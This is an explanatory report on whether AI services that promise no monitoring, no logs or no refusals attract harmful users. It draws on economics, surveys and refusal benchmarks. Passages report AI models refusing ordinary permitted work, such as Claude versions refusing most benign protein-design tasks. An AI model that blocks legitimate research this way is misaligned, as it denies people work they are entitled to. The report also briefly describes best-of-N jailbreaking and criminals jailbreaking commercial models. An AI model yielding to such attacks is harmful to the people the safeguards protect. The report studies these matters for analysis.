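# Adverse selection when AI providers compete on freedom from monitoring

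## What is a provider selling when it promises freedom from monitoring?

Companies that run AI assistants over the internet can usually see what their customers type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use that access to monitor for misuse. Automated programs scan conversations, the companies store some of what they scan, and employees read a small part of it. Monitoring supports a range of safeguards, meaning anything that stops or limits harmful use, from the model refusing to answer to a report to the police. Other providers compete by offering less monitoring or fewer safeguards. They promise in their advertising that no one will read the customer's conversations, that the service keeps no record of them, or that the model will answer any request.

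Many people have ordinary reasons to want an AI service that promises not to monitor them. Anyone whom another provider has refused, banned or reported also has a reason to want one. A provider that drops its safeguards may therefore end up with more than its share of customers who intend harm, which economists call adverse selection. Whether this happens depends first on which safeguards the provider drops, because some need much more information about the user than others.

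### What each safeguard needs to know

| Safeguard | What happens | Information the provider needs | If the provider stores no conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The conversation in progress | Still works |
| Classifier block | A separate program scans a request or an answer and stops it | Readable text, for a moment | Works on single messages, misses patterns across many |
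| Human review | Trained staff read a flagged conversation | Stored text, its context and the account's history | Staff have nothing to read |
| Ban | The provider closes the account | A lasting account and a way to recognise the same person later | Works only from a tally of past violations |
| Report to police | The provider sends what it knows to the authorities | Stored text and details that identify the user | The provider can pass on account details at most |

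Refusal requires the least information. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence. A model can do this using only the text it is given. Memory still helps, since some risks, according to the company, show only over a long conversation or across several.

Automated detection works alongside the model. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and suspect), blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. A classifier can in principle check a message and pass or block it without storing it, but Anthropic says some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different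 versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each version may look like an isolated request. Data extortion and state espionage campaigns also become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company therefore keeps all prompts and answers for its most capable line of models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. If its systems flag a chat as a breach of the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

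Human review requires still more information. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. At Anthropic, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A flag can allow access through a controlled process, but only for a small set of approved reviewers.

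A ban works only if the provider can tell who the user is. OpenAI says that it disables the offending account, closes the user's other accounts and tries to stop that person from opening new ones. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports two milder measures: ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Users can easily get around all of these measures if new accounts are free, which gives providers a reason to check identity documents. When OpenAI began to ask for government-issued identification before giving outside developers its latest models, the Human Rights Foundation, in *HRF's AI and Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025), objected that dissidents would have to choose between using the best technology and avoiding state surveillance.

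As a last step, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It is hard to know whether that is many or few because the company gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Child safety reports are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, all made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Governments also request user data, which a provider can hand over only if it holds it. In the same six months, OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other details such as account records.

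A Florida case shows how monitoring can lead to a criminal charge. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the arrest report, which says that Anthropic's platform detected the statements automatically and, because they were severe, referred them to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge under a state law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. Anthropic had not commented publicly, so the account of its procedure comes from investigators. The woman later said that she used AI like a "diary", and the sheriff told the public that users "are never truly anonymous".

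The reviewers needed stored text to compare the second message with the first, and the deputies needed some link between the account and a person to know where to go. The model could have refused without stored text or a known identity. Readers will differ on whether the case is an argument for or against monitoring. Someone who keeps a diary with a chatbot and has no violent thoughts may still conclude that a machine and possibly a stranger are reading it.

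### Three promises that advertising runs together

A service can promise that nobody reads your conversations, that it keeps nothing, or that it refuses nothing. These are separate commitments, and each disables different measures in the table above.

The promise that nobody reads is about access. It may rest on company policy, as with Anthropic's default, or on encryption that locks the provider out. The promise that nothing is kept is about time, and it is compatible with a classifier that inspects every message as it passes. The promise that nothing is refused concerns how the model behaves, and a provider can make it while storing every word under the customer's real name. (A fourth statement, that the company will not train future models on a conversation, often appears nearby. Anthropic makes it for its Incognito chats. It limits one use of the text and leaves open who reads it or how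 long it lasts.)

Maple AI is a current example of a provider that offers privacy alone. In its newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation recommends this assistant to people who fear state surveillance, because each account has a private key that encrypts both the user's messages and the model's replies. Encryption changes who can read a conversation but not how the model was trained. The newsletter also describes a protocol, built at Stanford with the software project Ollama, for running open-weight models (models whose parameters the developer has published) such as Google's Gemma privately on rented servers. Privacy of this kind mostly eliminates human review, bans for content and police reports, but a person who uses Gemma this way still meets the refusals that Google trained into it.

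The company abliteration.ai sells the opposite arrangement. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises a model that answers security and research prompts that other models refuse. On the same page, the company offers control over that model under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." A business customer writes its own rules, and the gateway then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. It sends a record of each decision, with a reason, to the customer's own logging system. In one sample entry, the gateway applies a rule against harm to others and refuses a request for help with exposing someone's identity on Twitter.

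The page also promises "zero retention by default", which is compatible with an audit trail because the customer keeps the log and the seller keeps nothing. This gives a bank or a hospital real oversight, since the employer watches its employees. But it doesn't restrain a person who signs up alone, because that person writes the policy, makes the request and reads the log.

Some services combine these promises. CPO Magazine's *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First "Brand Name" AI Chatbot in Venice.ai* reports that Venice.ai pledges to keep no chat logs and offers a model that seldom refuses requests. The combination matters because the promises appeal to different people.

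### Three kinds of customer

Privacy seekers want to keep their conversations from other people and don't object to the safeguards themselves. Dissidents are the clearest example. The Human Rights Foundation tells them to assume that a company or a government can collect anything they type into a public chatbot and trace it back to them, and the Chinese internet regulator had Maple AI removed from Apple's Chinese app store. Most privacy seekers face less serious risks. They want to discuss a medical worry, a failing marriage or a client's documents, and they would be satisfied if nobody read or kept what they typed.

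Lawful evaders choose a service to escape safeguards, but for a legal purpose. Abliteration.ai names the professionals in this group as its market: security teams that attack their own employer's systems, moderators who need examples of abuse to train a filter, and researchers. The group also includes writers of erotic or violent fiction. Mainstream providers add to it whenever they write a broad rule. Under OpenAI's changes of October 2026, ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attacker got them, and the company says the limit applies whatever the user's reason for asking. A historian of terrorism now has reason to look for another provider. Lawful evaders need a model that will answer their requests, and many would not mind if the provider kept logs.

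Harmful users are evaders who intend serious harm to others, such as fraud, intrusion into computer systems or abuse. All three promises are useful to them. A fraudster gains little from complete secrecy if the model refuses his requests, and if it answers in full but the service records the answers under his name, those records could be used as evidence against him. Everyone else, including lawful evaders, is treated here as an ordinary user.

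Customers sort themselves by intention, which no provider can see at signup and often can't see later. One of abliteration.ai's sample prompts is a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw "for our red team", and an intruder could type the same sentence.

### Adverse selection

George Akerlof described the effects of this sort of hidden information in 1970, in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example. Suppose that owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from nothing to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price of $10,000, though, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer will pay $10,000. Lowering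 the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. The average car on offer is never worth more than three quarters of its price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

Insurance is a closer comparison to AI services because the customer holds the hidden information. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, and 80 will each cost it $1,000 a year in medical bills while the other 20 will each cost $6,000. If the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, it might charge everyone the average cost of $2,000. But if the 80 healthy customers value the cover at only $1,500, they will leave. The insurer then loses $4,000 a year on each of the 20 who stay, until it raises the price or withdraws the plan. This is adverse selection, in which a seller's terms attract the customers who cost it most because it cannot tell customers apart in advance.

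When a customer signs up, an AI provider, like an insurer, knows little about how risky that customer is. A mainstream provider can learn more by monitoring its customers and can remove the worst of them. A provider that sells freedom from monitoring deliberately gives this up, much like an insurer that advertises it will never ask about anyone's health.

### Who pays for the harm

The comparison with insurance fails because an AI provider doesn't automatically bear the losses its customers cause. An insurer pays for a sick customer's care, but a harmful user of an AI service mostly injures people who have no dealings with the provider, such as the victim of a fraud or the target of a stalker. That user pays the monthly fee like anyone else and may be an excellent customer financially. The provider may therefore never face the losses that force an insurer to change its terms, and it could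 collect a very bad mix of users and stay profitable for years. It suffers only if something shifts the losses back to it. Courts and regulators can do this, as can payment firms that refuse to process its charges. A damaged reputation can too, though it has less effect on a company whose customers came for the absence of rules.

OpenAI has begun to face legal action over harm involving ChatGPT users. A student wounded in the shooting at Florida State University alleges in a complaint that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it over nearly a year, advising him on the best times to attack and how to get the most media coverage, according to Mealey's, in *Injured Woman Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan Florida State Shooting* (2026). Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena over the same attack. In California, a woman is suing OpenAI over a man who stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI flagged him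 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, and that a human team reviewed it the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She also alleges that the company failed to warn the people he was targeting, though the logs named them, or to suspend his access.

No court has yet upheld these allegations. The California complaint relies on what OpenAI's own monitoring found, which is a problem for the view that liability will correct the market. If the provider had read and kept nothing, the plaintiff would have had far less evidence. A court might still treat deliberate ignorance as negligence. If it did not, companies that monitor their users would face more liability for harm than companies that promise not to.

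## When does an unmonitored service attract harmful users disproportionately?

An unmonitored service attracts harmful users disproportionately if a larger share of them choose it than of ordinary users. To put this in numbers, let p be the share of harmful users among everyone who uses AI services. Let h be the share of those harmful users who choose the unmonitored service, and o the share of ordinary users who choose it. Harmful customers then make up a fraction ph of the whole population and ordinary customers a fraction (1 − p)o, so the harmful share of the service's customers is

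ph / (ph + (1 − p)o)

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which compare harmful customers with ordinary ones instead of with the total:

odds at the service = [p / (1 − p)] × [h / o]

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds that a user in the population is harmful. If p is 1%, there is one harmful user for every 99 ordinary users. The other factor, h/o, is the selection ratio. If it is 1, the service has the same mix of users as the population. If it is above 1, harmful users are more common at the service than in the population, which is adverse selection. They are less common there if the ratio is below 1.

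Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people use AI services, that 1% of them are harmful users, and that 40% of the harmful users choose the unmonitored service. That service then has 400 harmful customers. Their share of its customers depends on how many ordinary people also choose it.

| Share of ordinary users who choose the service | Ordinary customers | Harmful customers | Selection ratio | Harmful share of customers |
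|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 400 | 20 | 17% |
| 20% | 19,800 | 400 | 2 | 2% |

In the bottom row, a harmful user is still twice as likely as an ordinary one to choose the service, yet 98 of every 100 customers are ordinary. The company's claim that nearly all its customers are harmless and a critic's claim that criminals prefer the service would both be true.

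Nobody can calculate the selection ratio from a list of customers alone, because it also depends on p, the share of harmful users in the population. If investigators found that 5% of a service's customers were harmful, the ratio would be about 5 if p were 1%, and exactly 1 if p were 5%. For AI services, p is uncertain and changes with the definition of serious harm.

### The mix of customers and the amount of harm

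The service has 400 harmful customers in every row of the table. Adding thousands of ordinary customers makes it look far more respectable but doesn't reduce the harm those 400 do. The total harm depends on how many harmful users choose the service and how much more harm they can do with it than without it.

Suppose each of the 400 harmful customers does $10,000 of damage a year with the service's help. If the service closed, they might switch to an open-weight model on their own computers and still do $9,000 of damage each. The service would then be responsible for $400,000 of extra harm a year, although its customers did $4 million of damage. If their next best option let them do only $2,000 of damage each, the service would be adding $3.2 million. The number of harmful customers is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much harm the service adds.

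The mix of users still matters for other decisions. If the police know only that a person uses the service, the chance that the person is a harmful user is 80% in the top row and 2% in the bottom row. A regulator who closes the service takes it away from 400 harmful users in both cases, but also from 99 ordinary users in the top row and 19,800 in the bottom row.

In practice, the number of harmful users may grow as ordinary customers join. The ordinary customers' subscriptions could pay for a better model, which would attract more harmful users too.

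### Trust seals on websites

h and o are hard to observe because harmful users hide. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) measures what sort of applicant a lax gatekeeper attracts by studying websites, which are easier to check than people. TRUSTe, the best-known of several certifiers, sold a seal that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. It relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money whenever it rejected an applicant. Honest sites gained some credibility from the seal, but sites that planned to send spam or install spyware arguably had more to gain.

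To judge which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs automatically visited websites. The programs gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages it received. They also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this. The sample was roughly half a million sites that were among the web's most popular, according to a large American internet provider.

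Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. The sorting formula gives a selection ratio of about 2.2, because 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites held the seal and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones did. Edelman derives the same comparison from Bayes' rule, which implies that a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to hold it.

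Here too, the mix is a separate question from the total. Just over 5% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, and those 50 sites were less than 0.4% of all the untrustworthy sites in the sample. Stricter certification would have protected visitors who relied on the seal, but more than 13,000 untrustworthy sites operated without it.

Popular or commercial sites might differ from others in ways unrelated to the seal, so Edelman controlled for traffic and type of address (.com, .org or other). Because complicated sites can fail an automated test in more ways than simple ones, Edelman also repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy in every version of the analysis, though the association was weaker in the last.

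A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter rules. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and evaluators examined them in detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This fits the idea that stricter checks keep bad applicants away, but the numbers are too small to establish it. The difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimate was that BBBOnLine sites were less trustworthy than others, but that difference was not significant either. The checks also limited the programme's size. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

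TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when Edelman published an early version. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four certified sites as offenders. According to TRUSTe, two had left the programme, and a third had never held the seal but appeared on TRUSTe's member list because of a database error. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that one of the two sites that left had held the seal for more than 13 months, and that six near-identical sister sites of the third had also been on the list.

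SiteAdvisor's harshness would not explain the gap by itself, because the company applied the same tests to sites without the seal. The database error is a more serious problem, since the result depends on only 50 sites. But even if all seven listings were mistakes and all seven sites were among the 50, removing them would leave 43 bad sites out of 917, or 4.7%, which is still nearly twice the rate elsewhere.

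### What changes the two shares

People choose an unmonitored service when its benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks, such as a higher price, a worse model or the time spent finding it. A change that matters equally to harmful and ordinary users moves h and o together and leaves the mix the same, but one that matters more to either group changes the selection ratio.

Judging by research on internet fraud, price can affect selection in either direction. Phishers, who set up fake websites to steal passwords, need a constant supply of new web addresses because the old ones soon end up on blocklists. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) used blocklists from August 2023 to January 2024 to identify about 28,000 addresses that phishers had registered themselves. It used one statistical model to estimate how the number of malicious registrations varied with the seller's terms, and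 another to estimate which terms distinguished malicious registrations from legitimate ones. The number of malicious registrations corresponds roughly to h, and the comparison with legitimate ones corresponds roughly to the selection ratio.

A price one dollar lower was associated with 6.6% more malicious registrations, and free web hosting with 88% more. Neither clearly changed the proportion of malicious to legitimate registrations, so both seem to have attracted legitimate customers as well. A regulator who looked only at that proportion would conclude that free hosting was harmless, despite the increase in phishing addresses.

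Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and a $10 discount with about 14% higher odds that a given registration was malicious. Restrictions on who could register, such as a rule that customers must come from a certain region, were associated with 63% fewer malicious registrations but only 19% lower odds, presumably because they also put off many legitimate customers. These are correlations, and sellers with strict rules may differ from others in ways the models don't account for.

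The comparison with AI services has limits. Phishers buy addresses in bulk, so a small discount adds up. A fraudster with one chatbot subscription will hardly notice saving a few dollars, although one who generates millions of messages might.

Quality probably matters more than price to someone choosing a chatbot, and it has given harmful users a reason to stay with mainstream models. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 discussions from 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. Participants liked models they could run on their own computers, because these refused less and no provider could monitor their use. But they complained that such models were much weaker than ChatGPT or Claude, and many tried to jailbreak the commercial models, or trick them into answering. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 discussions about legal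 products. WormGPT, the most frequently mentioned tool sold for crime, came up in 13 of the 50 discussions about malicious products.

Another study of cybercrime forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), reports that discussion of "Dark AI" products has declined since early 2024, as users turned mostly to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024 jailbreaking became frustrating too, because a working jailbreak usually lasted a week at most. Jailbreaks kept working on open models run offline, which nobody could update remotely, but those models were slow, demanding to run and much lower in quality. The study concludes that safeguards on mainstream models make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

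Forum posts are imperfect evidence because some posters may be undercover analysts, as Dupont and colleagues point out, and skilled offenders have reasons to keep their best methods to themselves. Both studies also use posts from 2025 or earlier, and open-weight models have improved since. The studies are better evidence of what offenders care about than of how many would choose an uncensored service today. If poor quality was keeping h down, h has probably risen.

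Fear of punishment pushes harmful users towards unmonitored services. Experienced forum members in the study by Dupont and colleagues generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and warned that no online model was truly private. A criminal who chooses a no-log service lowers the expected penalty, which is the chance of arrest multiplied by the loss an arrest would cause. Suppose an arrest would be as bad for a fraudster as losing $200,000, and stored logs raise the chance of arrest by one percentage point. Avoiding those logs is then worth $2,000, far more than the price of a typical subscription. Ordinary users face no such penalty, so this motive raises h without changing o.

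A promise not to monitor, however, attracts harmful users only if they believe it. The same forum members suspected that AI services built for criminals might be police traps, or might contain hidden code to steal the data their customers had stolen. They may well trust a no-log promise more when it comes from a legitimate company with many lawful customers.

A service that is hard to find will tend to have few customers and a high selection ratio, because a determined offender may keep looking for it while someone who merely dislikes monitoring gives up. If the service appears in an app store, it should gain both harmful users and other users. The number of other users will probably rise by a larger factor, so harmful users would make up a smaller share of customers even though there are more of them.

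Advertising affects which ordinary people are interested, since a promise of privacy appeals to many who have no use for a model that never refuses. Two companies could therefore sell the same uncensored, no-log model under different slogans and have different selection ratios. A reputation for serving criminals would raise the ratio further if it drove ordinary customers away.

### When selection runs the other way

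The selection ratio can also fall below 1. *Advantageous Selection* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes that a passenger should worry about a taxi driver who isn't wearing a seat belt. The driver has more to lose in a crash, and so has a reason to drive carefully, but people who don't wear seat belts tend to take other risks too.

Life insurance is similar. The post argues that people who buy a lot of cover tend to eat well and go to the doctor, whereas the standard theory says they probably know that they are in poor health. Economists call it advantageous selection when the people keenest to buy are those who cost the seller least. Hemenway's *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (1992) made an early case for it with survey evidence that people who had liability cover for their cars were less likely than others to drink and drive.

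Both kinds of selection can operate in one market. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry followed a sample of elderly Americans from 1995 to 2000, 11% of whom had long-term care insurance. They found adverse selection, in that people who expected to enter a nursing home were more likely to have the insurance and more likely to enter one, even after controlling for the information insurers used. Yet insured people as a whole were no more likely to enter a nursing home than the uninsured.

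The explanation seems to be that cautious people bought the insurance too, and their lower risk roughly offset the higher risk of other buyers. People who always wore a seat belt were about 5 percentage points more likely to have the insurance and about 6 points less likely to enter a nursing home. Wealthier people showed the same pattern.

Whether cautious customers help the seller depends on the product. *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets* (Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry, 2008) examined five insurance markets and found that people who took fewer risks were more likely to hold each of the five kinds of cover. Such people also tend to live longer, which saves life insurers money but costs annuity sellers money, because an annuity pays the customer an income until death.

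Privacy might attract cautious people in the same way. Someone who pays for an encrypted assistant may be less likely than average to commit fraud. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4% of ordinary users and 2% of harmful users chose such a service. The selection ratio would be 0.5, and if harmful users were 1% of the population, they would make up about 0.5% of the customers. Hemenway's result gives this some support, since drunk drivers endanger other people as well as themselves. But harmful users also have a stronger reason than most people to want secrecy, and the insurance studies don't indicate which effect would be larger for AI.

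Advantageous selection is most plausible for a service like Maple AI, which offers privacy but keeps the model's refusals, because secrecy alone is of limited use to a fraudster. It is much less plausible for a service that advertises a model without refusals, because caution gives users no obvious reason to want one.

An average can also hide adverse selection, as it did in the nursing home data. A no-log service might attract both unusually careful people and people with crimes to conceal. Its customers would then look no worse on average than the general population, even though the criminals chose it because it kept no logs.

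## How many ordinary users want privacy or fewer refusals?

The worked examples used invented figures for o, the share of ordinary users who choose an unmonitored service. The harmful share of customers in those examples depended heavily on o. The available surveys measure what people would pay for privacy and how much they dislike refusals, but they do not measure o directly.

### What people say they would pay for privacy

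*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on privacy. In June 2026, Zou, who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users.

Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also take neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each choice concerned a task that the respondent already used AI for, and the tasks varied in sensitivity.

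Zou then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which each feature changes a plan's appeal by a fixed amount:

appeal = a × (human review) + b × (training) + c × (sponsored answers) + d × (price)

People are more likely to choose a plan the more appealing it is compared with the other one. Dividing a by d converts the dislike of human review into money, and showed that human review put people off a plan as much as an extra $11.20 a month would.

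| Feature | Value of avoiding it, per month | Gain in the chance of choosing a plan without it | Value for non-sensitive tasks | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | 11.6 points | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 6.7 points | No clear change | No clear change |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 3.1 points | $2.42 | $4.35 |

People minded having humans read their conversations nearly four times as much as having the conversations used for training, although training gets more attention in public debate. A provider might therefore satisfy much of the demand for privacy by stopping its staff from reading conversations, even if its classifiers still scanned them. But the plans in the experiment did not vary automated scanning, so it did not measure how much people would pay to avoid it.

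Demand for a service that keeps nothing may be weaker. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents would give a chatbot their chat history in exchange for more personalized answers, but not their search history or email. In a late 2025 survey conducted mostly through technology forums on Reddit, long-term memory was the second most requested new feature, after image and video generation (Awan, Munaf and Noor, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). A no-log service must either go without long-term memory or store it on the customer's own device.

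### Why so few people have paid for it

More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Even 18% is probably too high an estimate of demand for a specialised service. Only about a third of respondents were paying for any assistant, so some of the 18% presumably meant an ordinary subscription with better privacy settings.

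Zou explains the gap mainly by ignorance. About 60% of respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as using temporary chats, deleting their history or staying signed out. Those who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more measures than similar people who did not, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. But people who care about privacy are more likely to look up the policy, so informing everyone else might change behaviour less than these figures suggest. Together, the factors in Zou's model accounted for only 18% of the variation in how many measures people took.

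The experiment may also overstate what people would pay. Respondents learned about human review when they chose, but a real customer may never learn of it. The experiment also didn't vary answer quality, whereas a real privacy service may run a weaker model.

The prices were also hypothetical. An extra dollar a month lowered the chance that someone would choose a plan by only about one percentage point, and the $11.20 figure depends on that weak response. If people reacted twice as strongly to real prices, the same dislike of human review would be worth $5.60. Other evidence suggests that subscribers care about price. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25% price rise, 57% said they would downgrade, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools, though that question was also hypothetical and the sample was small.

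An average price is also not enough to tell how many people would pay it. An average of $11.20 could mean that most users would pay about that much, or that a minority would pay far more and the rest almost nothing. A provider that charges $15 a month for privacy would find few buyers in the first case but could sell to the minority in the second.

The survey can still narrow the range for o. If 18% of ordinary users chose the unmonitored service in the earlier example, it would have 17,820 ordinary customers and 400 harmful ones, so 2.2% of its customers would be harmful. But Zou's figures for small assistants suggest that far fewer would make it their main service. Nearly half of respondents had heard of Perplexity, and nearly half had heard of DeepSeek, yet only about 0.5% used either one as their main assistant. At 0.5%, the unmonitored service would have 495 ordinary customers, and 45%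 of its customers would be harmful.

### How much users dislike refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) is the largest study of how users react to refusals, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it covers models that are long out of date. It used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons.

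Visitors preferred ordinary answers in 36% of the comparisons that included one. Ethical refusals, in which the model declines because a request seems unsafe or improper, won only 8% of their comparisons, and 4% of those against ordinary answers. Technical refusals, in which the model says it lacks some ability or information, won 16% overall and 13% against ordinary answers. Both kinds of refusal leave the visitor without an answer, so Pasch suggests that ethical refusals may do worse because people also find them patronising.

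Visitors were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly improper. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of comparisons on unflagged prompts, 11% on flagged ones, and 15% on prompts flagged as illicit. Even on illicit prompts, refusals lost 34% of the time and tied about half the time. Finer comparisons between categories are unreliable because the paper prints identical results for sexual and violent prompts, which may be a mistake.

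An Arena visitor who prefers the other answer to a refusal might not switch providers over it, since choosing between two answers on one screen takes no effort. Ethical refusals also made up only 2.7% of all answers. Arena visitors choose to take part, and some may come to test the models' limits.

How a provider refuses also affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the user's actual motive made almost no difference. A mainstream provider may therefore keep many lawful users who might otherwise leave, without giving harmful users the details they want.

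Some people choose an assistant for its rules. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 26 of 170 complaints were about excessive refusals or blocked creative work, second only to the 38 about invented facts. xAI's Grok was the one assistant whose users rated content policy as their strongest reason for choosing it, though only 26 Grok users answered. These users had found looser rules at a large company and did not need an uncensored service.

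### Refusals in 2026

On many lawful topics, AI models now refuse so rarely that users would gain little from a provider that refuses less. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, 17 questions about each of 400 books. Americans had tried to remove 200 of the books from schools or libraries, and the other 200 were comparable but had no record of such challenges. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals, 27 of them about the challenged books. The models more often added warnings, which appeared in 45% of answers about challenged books and 33% of answers about the others.

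The result was similar for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages and counted a refusal only when the model gave no useful information. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 0.44% of questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. Refusals were more frequent in less common languages, such as Zulu, in which GPT-4o refused 2% of questions.

Users who want an AI to write lawful erotica, not just discuss a novel, however, still have a reason to leave the largest provider. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), OpenAI had repeatedly postponed its planned "adult mode" by September and had set no launch date, so ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

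Providers differ greatly in how they handle biology requests. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the protein. The benign version used a human protein with no known security risk, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, because each asked for help making something more harmful and gave no legitimate purpose. In May 2026, they gave each prompt to 19 models, five times per model.

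| Model | Refused benign tasks | Refused dual-use tasks | Refused openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Anthropic's refusals of benign tasks more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The older version already refused every dual-use task, so the change blocked more legitimate research without stopping any additional dual-use tasks in this test. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same reason, which suggests a filter applying a general policy rather than a model evaluating each request.

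A biologist whom Claude refuses can switch to Grok, which refused only 3% of the benign tasks but every openly harmful request. Switching to Grok would not help someone with harmful aims get answers to openly harmful requests, but switching to Mistral Large 3 would help a great deal. Differences among mainstream providers can therefore lead the two groups to different services before either considers an uncensored one. However, a researcher may not know which provider to try, or may have an employer that allows only one.

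Later models have also differed in how often they refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, and that its Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the firm Vals AI, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the service sent about 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions, to an older Claude model.

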